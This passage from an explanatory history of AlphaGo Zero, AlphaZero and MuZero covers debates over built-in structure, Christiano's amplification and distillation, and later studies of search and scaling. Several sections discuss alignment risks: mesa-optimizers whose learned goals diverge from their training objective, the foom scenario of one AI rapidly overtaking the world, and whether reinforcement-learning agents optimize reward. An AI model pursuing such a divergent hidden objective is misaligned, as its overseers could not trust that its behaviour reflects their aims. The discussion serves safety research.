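Here a stands for the algorithms a system starts with, r for its initial ways of representing things, k for its initial knowledge and e for its experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and very little a, perhaps only a rule for adjusting weights in response to rewards. AlphaGo Zero started with much more, including the rules, the board and Monte Carlo tree search, which is both an algorithm and a way of representing a game. Its programmers also chose convolutional layers, which detect the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board, so the network need not learn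 it separately for each location, and they added a procedure for rotating and reflecting positions. Marcus concluded that the program was a hybrid that used deep learning within a structure taken partly from classical symbolic AI.

Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick actions, and had no tree search. He thought the Atari program would fail at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to what its programmers had built in. He had not tested this, and he was speculating when he suggested that DeepMind had done so and not reported the failure. DeepMind's figures support him about search, since AlphaGo Zero's network was 2,130 Elo points weaker without it. They give less support to other built-in features he listed, such as the use of the board's symmetries.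 AlphaZero did not use them and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40, though the match did not control for the amount of training.

Marcus also doubted that the method would apply widely. Go, chess and shogi are two-player games with no chance and no hidden information. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board or try to lose without relearning the game, while AlphaGo Zero might need retraining from scratch for either. He expected other problems to require other built-in mechanisms, such as operations on syntactic trees for language.

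Richard Sutton, who had developed the learning method behind TD-Gammon, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that for 70 years AI researchers had built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped in the short run, but these programs then lost to simpler methods that could use more computation. Because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, methods that improve with more of it eventually win. Sutton wrote that search and learning seem to improve in this way without limit. AlphaGo Zero uses both, with computation going to generate training games through self-play and to examine positions through search. He advised researchers to build in only general methods of discovery, not what people have already discovered.

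Marcus and Sutton both accept that people wrote the tree search. Marcus counts it as innate structure suited to a certain class of problems, and Sutton counts it as a general way of using computation. Each has a point, because a tree search contains no knowledge of good Go, but someone has to specify which moves are legal, what position each one leads to and who has won at the end. In Go, the rules supply all of this. A program advising a government on a trade treaty would have nothing comparable to search with, and Sutton does not discuss where such a program would get this information.

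Sutton's account explains why AlphaGo Zero grew stronger after DeepMind removed the human games and handmade features, and why nearly the same program then worked in chess and shogi. It explains less well why success in Go took so long. Programmers had been running Monte Carlo tree search on faster and faster computers since 2006, but their programs still played at amateur level until deep networks gave them better evaluations. Redesigning the network then raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by about 1,200 Elo points with the same training games. Even Deep Blue, whose success Sutton credits to massive search, relied on a largely handmade evaluation. AlphaGo Zero still depended heavily on human ingenuity, but most of it went into general methods rather than facts about Go.

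Marcus can explain why a network without search fell short, but he offers no rule for identifying which structures the next problem will need. He conceded that his case for what to build in was the weaker half of his argument, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many problems. Large language models handle grammar fluently without any built-in operations on syntactic trees, which counts against one of his specific expectations.

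Neither has changed his mind. Sutton told Scientific American for *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, published in November 2025, that adding a symbolic, handcrafted element to today's AI is "probably a mistake". But the article also reports that when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence, the vast majority said no.

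In March 2026, ten years after the match with Lee Sedol, Demis Hassabis also predicted that AlphaGo's search and planning would be critical for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across subjects as well as people do (*From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis, 2026). He expects them to be combined with specialized tools and the model of the world that Google's Gemini learns from text, images and video. He names AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's search to prove theorems, as AlphaGo's most direct descendant. But mathematical proof, like Go, has exact rules and a definite way to tell success from failure, so AlphaProof is limited evidence for search in areas that have neither.

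Marcus now calls such combinations neurosymbolic, and Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, consider them the most promising path to AI that reasons robustly. His recent examples include Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argues that it is better because of the conventional program around its language model, which contains 486 branch points of if-then logic, and not because of scaling. In a May 2026 post on X, Marcus (2026) called the AI companies' adoption of such tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

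Testing the claim about Claude Code would require comparing the same language model with and without the surrounding program. Claude Code is also quite different from AlphaGo, because if-then logic sends a model's output along paths a programmer set in advance, whereas tree search generates possible futures and compares them. The success of one is therefore weak evidence for the other, even though Marcus's term covers both.

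### Whether a simple design could gain general ability quickly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) after the second game of the Seoul match. The post discussed how AlphaGo won games that had seemed evenly balanced to human players. He later added a note that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the post.

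After AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky returned to his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it soon overtakes the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected progress to come from accumulated knowledge of each field and from specialized components made by many companies, so no single laboratory would get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter much more, as it seemed to have done when human brains evolved from those of other apes.

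Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the new program as evidence for his side of the debate. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program had improved. One laboratory had done this with a simpler design than before and without a market of outside suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to far surpassing them all. This had happened without any program redesigning itself, the process central to Yudkowsky's earlier argument. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed. He also acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself.

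Hanson replied that the dispute was about ability across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. He agreed that design can matter a lot within a single tool. But most useful software combines simple tools, and the main difficulty is managing the resulting complexity. He expected broadly capable AI to be similar. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

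AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a program can excel without accumulated human knowledge when it can practise easily and always find out who won. Most paid work does not meet those conditions. Yudkowsky opened his post by noting that the program used four TPUs, but those only ran the finished program, and training took far more. The group at University College London had found the same training loop independently, so DeepMind's lead seems to have come mainly from its hardware and engineering. Yudkowsky allowed for that explanation.

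In the discussion that followed, a commenter who found Hanson more convincing said that a long record of AI systems growing more capable without growing more complicated would strongly support Yudkowsky. Large language models have since come closer to such a record than AlphaGo Zero did, because one fairly simple design learned to translate, write programs and answer questions in many fields. Yudkowsky later wrote that even he had not expected so little complexity to be enough. He also concluded that if more computation alone can bring a system to roughly human level, the world might spend some time with AI that is very capable but not yet superintelligent, which would make foom less abrupt.

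### Christiano's amplification and distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it is unclear where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. Paul Christiano (2017), an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that AlphaGo Zero repeatedly improves its policy by searching and then trains its network to imitate the result. If researchers could improve a policy without corrupting its aims, the same loop might produce a very capable system that still pursued its designers' aims.

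His scheme corresponds to AlphaGo Zero as follows:

| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Christiano's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement | The network's move probabilities p and value v | A weak policy, A, which predicts what the whole system will decide |
| Amplification: more computation improves the judgement | Tree search with 1,600 simulations per move | Many calls to A, for example to answer the parts of a question separately |
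| Distillation: training makes the quick judgement imitate the improved one | The network learns to match the search's visit counts | A learns to give the amplified answer directly |
| Correction from outside | The result of each finished game | None in the basic scheme |

Suppose A can answer simple questions, and someone asks whether a town should build a bridge. The amplified system calls A first to divide up the question, then to estimate the cost, the traffic and the state of the riverbed, and finally to combine the answers. Training teaches A to give the combined answer in one step. The next round starts with a more capable A, which can handle the parts of a harder question. The process converges when amplification no longer changes A's answers, just as AlphaGo Zero would have nothing left to learn from a search that always matched its network's output.

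Christiano hoped that "thinking longer", by consulting a well-intentioned policy many times, could make the policy both smarter and better aligned. He did not propose using tree search itself outside games. He wrote that applying it to a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, for the same reason that Omohundro and Bostrom had given for fearing maximizers.

The analogy is weakest in the last row of the table. If AlphaGo Zero's network overrates a position, the program will tend to lose from there and training will lower the estimate. Christiano counted playing the game to its end as part of AlphaGo Zero's amplification, but his examples outside Go have no equivalent step. Suppose a question has ten parts, A answers each correctly 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the whole answer wrong. The amplified answer is then right only 60% of the time,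 and distillation trains A to reproduce the wrong answers along with the right ones.

Charlie Steiner raised the same difficulty in the comments on a 2019 republication of the post. He wrote that even a game between two bad players has a winner, which provides a signal that A lacks. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than his scheme and more likely to be stable.

Yudkowsky objected to amplification on other grounds in a critique published by MIRI. He argued that a system made of aligned parts may not itself be aligned. Many copies of A might together carry out an optimization algorithm that no single copy understands, so none of them could tell whether its purpose was good or bad. Another commenter under the republished post, Ofer, thought that distillation was the harder step to make safe, because ordinary training gives no assurance about what kind of network it produces.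 Christiano estimated in 2017 that the basic strategy had a chance "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually producing benign agents at the state of the art.

### Programmed search and learned search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made the worry about training precise. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone does not determine whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but does no searching, and the optimizer in that case is the person who designed it.

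Training searches through possible network weights, so Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and call its goal, such as a high reward, the base objective. Training might produce a network that also runs a search. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and the goal of its search the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, because training selects networks by their outputs rather than by the aims that produced them.

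For example, suppose a program is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, and all the doors it sees in training are red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the second network would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the older problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want, which Samuel had already faced in checkers.

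They used Go, chess and shogi to explain why training might favour networks that search. Training can amortize the optimization, or it can produce a network that optimizes directly in each situation. They describe the total optimization applied to each situation as

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

P is the optimization available in training, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. N is the number of different situations, x is the optimization the network itself performs in each one, and f(x) is the amount of optimization needed in training to produce a network that can do this. Training has to divide its remaining optimization among all N situations, but the network can apply all of its own search to the current one.

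If P = 1,000 and each unit of x uses 20 units of training, x can be at most 50. With 10 situations, a network that does no searching gets 100 units of optimization for each, while one that searches as much as possible gets 50. With 100 situations, the first gets only 10 for each, while the second still gets 50. Board games have far more positions than training can prepare for one at a time. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that if someone could train a network like the Atari one to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

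Hubinger and colleagues described the formula as a toy model, and it assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy. A network can often reuse what it has learned, because many positions resemble each other. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was only slightly weaker than the full program that beat Fan Hui. It may have learned to look ahead to some extent, or it may have relied on pattern recognition. Later researchers found signs of look-ahead in other game-playing networks. Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments, and they thought it would be hard to tell whether a network was a mesa-optimizer, partly because people could not interpret its inner workings well enough. They did not believe that the systems of 2019 produced dangerous mesa-optimizers.

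Researchers considered programming the search by hand, as DeepMind did, as a precaution against mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that carry out their own search to meet an objective. A network that already works with a strong search gains less from learning to do its own. Programmers can also directly train the objective that a hand-coded search uses. AlphaZero's value function, for instance, learns to predict the result of the game, so training corrects a false prediction even if it led to good moves. If a mesa-optimizer's mistaken objective led to good moves, training would not correct it.

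Even when programmers write the search themselves, the learned objective may still be wrong in unfamiliar situations, because many different value functions can fit the same training data. The search can then favour positions that the value function overrates. AlphaGo's programmers wrote all of its search, yet its value network still misjudged the fourth game against Lee Sedol.

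## MuZero and what search adds to a trained network, 2019–2024

AlphaZero's search needs the exact rules of each game, which DeepMind supplied, but few problems outside board games come with such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepMind's MuZero, which runs nearly the same tree search but learns from experience what its moves lead to. Other researchers then used MuZero, AlphaZero and similar programs to measure how much a trained network gains from search, and to test whether search can find good plans unlike anything the network has practised.

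### Looking ahead in a learned model

MuZero predicts only what a tree search uses: the reward for each action, the value of the state that follows and the prior probabilities of the next actions. Many earlier programs that learned a model of a video game tried to predict the next screen image. Planning with predicted images takes a lot of computation, and much of the model's capacity goes into details that don't affect the score.

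MuZero uses three neural networks. One of them, the representation function h, turns recent observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. In Atari games, the observations are the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them.

s(0) = h(recent observations)

The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action a, and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state:

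(r(k), s(k)) = g(s(k−1), a(k)),

where k counts the imagined steps. The prediction function f does the job of AlphaZero's network, producing priors p and a value v from a hidden state:

(p(k), v(k)) = f(s(k)).

MuZero's hidden state is trained only to produce accurate predictions, so it does not have to resemble the board or the screen, or contain enough information to reconstruct the position.

Before each move, MuZero computes s(0) from the real position and makes it the root of a tree. A simulation follows AlphaZero's selection rule down the tree until it comes to an action that the search has not yet tried there. MuZero then calls g once for the reward and the next hidden state, and f once for the priors and value of that state. It adds the state to the tree and passes the result back along the path. Video games give points along the way, so after l steps the result at the root combines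 all the predicted rewards with the last value estimate:

G = r(1) + γ · r(2) + … + γ^(l−1) · r(l) + γ^l · v(l).

Suppose a path has two actions. The predicted reward is 10 points for the first and 0 for the second, and the value at the end is 50. DeepMind set the discount factor γ to 0.997 for Atari, so G = 10 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 50 ≈ 59.7. The selection rule needs values on a fixed scale, so MuZero rescales them using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree. If those are 40 and 65, a value of 59.7 becomes (59.7 − 40) / (65 − 40) ≈ 0.79.

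Inside the tree, MuZero's search can now consider illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give them very low priors because they never occur in the games it trains on. The search can also continue past checkmate. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves in the real position, and the real game still supplies the rewards.

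To train the three functions together, DeepMind takes a stretch of a recorded game, computes the hidden state at its start and applies the dynamics function to the five actions that MuZero actually took next. Training then reduces

loss = Σ [ L(u(t+k), r(k)) + L(z(t+k), v(k)) + L(π(t+k), p(k)) ] + c · ‖θ‖², summed over k from 0 to 5,

where each L measures the error of one prediction. The predicted reward r should match the observed reward u, and the priors p should match the search's visit counts π, as in AlphaGo Zero. The value v should match z, which in board games is the final result. In Atari, z adds up the real rewards over the next several steps and then uses the search's own value estimate for the state that the game has reached. The last term discourages large weights.

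### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, although its network used less computation for each position. In Go, MuZero trained with searches lasting about 0.1 seconds. When DeepMind let both programs search for up to 10 seconds a move, 100 times longer, MuZero still played as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator.

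Model-free methods, which learn a policy or value function without using a model to look ahead, had done best on Atari games. Across 57 games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of the human testers' level, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, and it beat R2D2 in 42 of them. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze, which repeatedly searches old games again with the latest network, reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, compared with 431% for the best earlier model-free program that used as few frames.

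Search at play time helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. Scores improved slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and levelled off, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which means following the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. When they trained the same network on Ms. Pacman with a standard model-free method and no search, it learned more slowly and scored much lower in the end.

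### What the visit counts compute

AlphaZero's designers had put together its selection rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the rule approximately computes. Let p(a) be the prior of each move, q(a) the search's estimate of its value, and y any policy. As the search runs, the share of visits that each move receives tracks the policy y that maximizes

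Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(p, y), with λ = c · √N / (m + N).

The first sum is the value to be expected from choosing moves according to y. KL(p, y) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/y(a)) is the KL divergence, which measures how far y has moved from the prior. It is zero when the two are the same, and it grows without limit as y drops a move that the prior supports. Researchers call a penalty of this kind regularization. Its weight λ depends on the number of simulations N, the number of legal moves m and the exploration constant c, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The best policy has the form

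y(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − q(a)),

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a position has two legal moves. The network gives the familiar move a prior of 0.9 and the surprising one 0.1, but the search values them at 0.5 and 0.6. With c = 1.5, and assuming that these values stay fixed, the formula gives:

| Simulations N | Penalty weight λ | Familiar move | Surprising move |
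|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.33 | 86% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 79% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 40% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 13% | 87% |

Shifting from the prior to the last row raises the expected value from 0.51 to 0.587. The KL divergence of this shift is about 1.53, so the penalty is 0.51 after 16 simulations, far more than the gain, but only 0.02 after 10,000. A program that plays the most visited move would switch to the surprising one after about 570 simulations. As simulations increase, the search goes from mostly following its prior to coming close to maximizing the estimated value, which matters for whether AlphaZero counts as a maximizer.

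Grill and colleagues proved that the selection rule always picks a move whose share of visits is no higher than its share in the exact solution, so each simulation tends to bring the shares closer to that solution. They add one extra visit to every move to avoid dividing by zero. If the exact solution stays fixed, no share can be off by more than (m − 1)/(m + N), which in the example is 5.6 percentage points after 16 simulations. In a real search the value estimates keep changing, so the solution that the visit counts approach changes too.

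They also tested a scaled-down MuZero that used the exact solution in place of visit counts. In Ms. Pacman, this version did far better than the ordinary one when both ran 5 simulations per move, and the two were roughly level from 24 simulations upward. When five visits are spread over as many as 18 actions, most actions receive no visits, so the counts give only a crude set of probabilities. Most of the improvement at 5 simulations came from giving the network a better training target.

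### Removing the planning from MuZero

A program like MuZero can use search to produce targets for the network and to choose moves, both during and after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these uses. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks: three Pac-Man and Atari games, control of three simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9 by 9 board. On their scale, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of full MuZero.

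| How the program used search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of look-ahead to produce targets, no search to choose moves | 46.7% |
| Full search to produce targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search to choose moves in training, one step for targets | 66.7% |
| Full search for both, none after training | 90.3% |
| Full search for both, and after training | 100% |

Search during training accounts for most of the difference between the weakest version of MuZero and the full version. Choosing moves by search helps training because a stronger player reaches situations that a weaker one would rarely see. Search after training added little in most tasks, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a jointed pendulum.

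Most of the tasks did not need deep search during training. Even in Sokoban and Go, networks became reasonably strong when the training searches looked only two steps ahead. Careful exploration further down the tree made a difference only in Go. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that simple planning may be enough to train a strong policy, and that many of the tasks researchers use to test planning may not require much of it.

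### Exchanging training for search in Hex

The two uses of search suggest a trade-off between computation during training and test-time compute, the computation spent on one problem after training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace the other. He trained about 200 AlphaZero networks of various sizes to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Snapshots played 1,024 games against each other. The best also played MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes and so set the top of the rating scale.

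In Hex, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, until play was nearly perfect. A player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of their games. Jones noticed that the same odds hold in a trivial game where each player draws one random number for each unit of computation and the highest number wins. He suggested that a Hex player might in effect have a pool of strategies that grows with its computation, but thought the matching odds might be a coincidence.

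On the 9 by 9 board, he then varied the size of the search from 1 to 512 positions. With ten times the training compute, a program could reach the same playing strength using about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. If every position takes the same compute to evaluate, a program that searched 450 positions per move would need about 30 after ten times the training, and about 2 after a hundred times.

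Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at test time than in training. He explained the result by pointing out that a search has to find a good move for only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions. Hubinger and colleagues had used the same contrast, between direct and amortized optimization, to explain why training might produce networks that search. In absolute terms, training for the extra factor of ten takes far more compute than one larger search. But training happens once and search happens at every move, so the better use of compute depends on how often people will use the program.

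Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied how AlphaZero scales in Connect Four and Pentago. They warned that their results might not carry over to games as large as Go and chess. If the results did carry over, DeepMind could have trained stronger players in the same time by using networks up to 100 times larger. But each evaluation would then have taken longer, leaving time for fewer simulations in a game with a clock.

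### Chess without look-ahead

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to put as much of a chess engine's search as possible into a network. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move.

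The program scores every legal move with the network and plays the one with the highest score. It never examines the opponent's possible replies, so Ruoss and colleagues describe it as playing without search, though it still lists and compares its options, as TD-Gammon did. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Memorization cannot explain this result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) attributed part of the result to how the network learned from Stockfish's estimates. Spreading each target over neighbouring values, instead of treating every other value as equally wrong, closed the gap between an earlier version and AlphaZero.

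The network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggested three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games while programs play on, programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups rarely play each other, which makes their ratings hard to compare.

The network evaluates each position without reference to earlier moves and may rate many moves as certain wins, so it can switch between winning plans without completing any. When its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program used Stockfish to choose among them. The rating of 2,895 therefore reflects play without search for most of the game, but with a search engine available to finish it.

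A separate tournament shows how much search added to networks trained through self-play. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network, one move ahead | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The new transformer scored 2,299 on the same scale, and Stockfish, with the time limit it had as the transformer's teacher, scored 2,711. Search raised each program's score more than 400 points above that of the better of its two networks. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size, training and the information they receive about earlier moves. Leela's developers have since built stronger networks. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes transformers that, according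 to Ruoss and colleagues, outplay Ruoss's transformers of similar size with less computation.

The grandmaster-level network still owes its strength to search, since its training examples all came from Stockfish's searches. Ruoss and colleagues could not close the gap to Stockfish and did not know whether a larger network would. They also thought that a network trained this way was unlikely to become much stronger than its teacher, whereas in expert iteration the search keeps improving on the network. The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, which are not comparable with the Lichess ratings.

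### Plans unlike those in training

Search might also help a program handle situations its training did not prepare it for. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then giving it new ones. Searching in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Using the real simulator instead helped more, especially for programs that had seen few mazes, but they still scored far below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved.

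They also found that performance collapsed when they replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the policy prior. This happened even when the search used the real simulator instead of a learned model. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than simply following the policy network. The value network had been trained on states reached by good play, so its errors were probably larger in states that follow a bad move. A search that tries every action is likely to reach some of these states and choose a bad move because its value is overestimated.

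In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts rewards. They trained 80 copies of MuZero on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. At many points in each task, they tried every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) and compared the predicted rewards with the actual ones. Predictions were less accurate for sequences that MuZero was less likely to take. Even for MuZero's own behaviour, errors grew as the sequences became longer.

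In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the same program learned later. This limits how much planning can improve a policy, because a search cannot identify a better policy if the model scores it incorrectly.

He and colleagues then had MuZero plan with its learned model or the real simulator, using either its own prior or equal priors for all actions. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value network's estimates with random playouts inside the model. Without MuZero's prior, planning in the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and did much worse than planning with the simulator in the pole task. With the prior, planning in the learned model improved somewhat on the policy network in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. They confirmed in the pole task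 that the prior steered the search towards actions whose results the model predicted more accurately.

The penalty that Grill and colleagues identified therefore saves simulations in MuZero, as in AlphaZero, and also keeps the search close to behaviour on which the model was trained. Because the penalty weakens as the search grows, a longer search relies more on the model's predictions for unfamiliar actions. This may partly explain why Hamrick and colleagues found that 625 simulations gave slightly lower scores than the 10 to 50 they normally used in the tasks other than Go.

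The tests by He and colleagues were harsh, since MuZero normally has its value network to rely on, and they covered only three fairly simple tasks. MuZero's long searches in Go show that a learned model can support much longer searches than those used in training when the game stays the same and the prior guides the search. During training, MuZero can also correct a mistaken plan, because it carries out the actions the search recommends and learns from the rewards that follow. A program planning for a situation it cannot practise in would not get that correction.

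## What AlphaZero optimizes, and where its evaluation fails, 2022–2026

AlphaZero's reward is +1 for a win, but for most of a game its search doesn't reach the end, so it compares moves using the value network's estimates of the outcome. Alignment researchers disagree about whether such a program optimizes the reward or the estimate. Both lead to the same moves wherever the estimate is accurate, so it matters how often the estimate is wrong and whether more search corrects it. Since 2022, several groups have measured this by attacking Go programs and by comparing programs like AlphaZero with perfect play.

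### The dispute over reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned the assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning will end up seeking reward. He called an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would qualify if it preferred reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Turner did not expect training to produce agents that primarily value reward.

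AlphaGo's self-play training illustrates Turner's reasoning. The result of each game determines whether the update makes a move more or less likely. The policy network itself receives only the board as input, and after training it picks moves without any reward to guide it. Training has strengthened whatever computations led to winning moves. These might include a representation of winning, or they might consist of many good shapes and habits, and the update doesn't determine which. In September 2023, Turner added a note that the post addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which include this update.

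AlphaZero falls outside that family because it uses the rules to look ahead. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), written while he worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, had discussed such systems. It compares what direct and amortized optimizers would do with unlimited computation. A direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem it is given, while an amortized optimizer would at most learn to predict perfectly what the solutions in its training data look like. If those solutions are mediocre, more computation makes it better at producing similar ones.

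Millidge concluded that a tree search with enough time can arrive at behaviour arbitrarily different from anything the program has done before. A network's behaviour in a new situation depends on how well it generalizes, and he expected it to stay close to past behaviour and to change predictably as networks grow. He thought the safety of a powerful direct optimizer would depend almost entirely on getting the objective right, while that of an amortized optimizer would also depend on the choice of training data. He also expected sudden jumps in ability to be less likely with amortized optimizers.

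Millidge described AlphaGo as a hybrid, with direct optimization at its core and amortized networks that reduce the computation the search needs. He thought general AI would probably also be a hybrid, though mostly amortized, because planning in an open-ended world takes so much computation. The safety argument is weaker if networks learn to search internally, as Hubinger and colleagues had suggested they might. Millidge thought this unlikely within a single pass through the networks of the time, which allows only a fixed number of steps, but he was unsure.

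In 2024, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, complained online that Turner's slogan ignored systems that plan. Turner replied that it applies to AlphaZero too. AlphaZero learns an evaluator from the reward and then uses search to improve on that evaluator, but in his view this does not make the whole system an optimizer of reward. He thought it might instead be optimizing something that accompanied reward during training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. He accepted that reward would be the target if most of the optimization came from searching on the reward itself.

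Gwern answered that Monte Carlo tree search does this in the long run. If the search runs long enough, it expands the whole game tree and scores every ending by the true result, which corrects errors in the network's estimates. A program that had learned to value captures would stop making them when the search showed that they led to a loss. Gwern compared the network to a cache, which stores earlier results to make a function faster without changing what it computes.

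Gwern also pointed out that when such programs are ahead in Go, they give up territory to make the win safer, and when they are behind, they take large risks, because their reward ignores the margin of victory. This shows that the programs are not simply trying to capture stones or territory. But it does not settle the disagreement between Gwern and Turner, because a value network that has learned to predict wins would also favour a safe win over a large one.

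### Unlimited search and a real budget

Much of the disagreement disappears when the two kinds of evidence in a search are written separately. After N simulations through a move a, the move's average value is

Q(a) = (Σ z + Σ v) / N,

where the first sum adds up the true results z of simulations that reached the end of a game, and the second adds up the network's estimates v for those that stopped earlier.

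Gwern's claim about convergence applies as N grows without limit. AlphaZero's selection rule keeps returning to every move with a prior above zero, and the game tree is finite, so eventually nearly every simulation ends in a finished game. The estimates from earlier simulations stay in the average, but their share shrinks towards zero. Kocsis and Szepesvári had proved a similar result for UCT.

With a realistic search budget, the first sum is usually empty until late in the game. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, so there are about 15.6 million possible three-move sequences. A search of 10 million positions could not cover them all, and the game may have more than a hundred moves left. While that sum is empty, the program's choice depends entirely on v. Turner is right that a learned estimate selects the move and that the program will follow this estimate when it is wrong. Gwern is also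 right that the estimate comes only from the reward, and that training and search both tend to correct it.

Gwern's argument also assumes that the search uses the game's exact rules. MuZero searches inside a learned model, so its search never reaches a real finished game. With unlimited search, it would find the best plan according to the model, even if the model is inaccurate.

Experiments in Go can't test Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because the program can choose only legal moves and none of them yields the reward without a win. Experiments in games can show how far the learned estimate departs from the reward and how search affects that gap, but not what a similar planner would do if it had access to the mechanism that issues the reward.

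### Adversaries that beat KataGo

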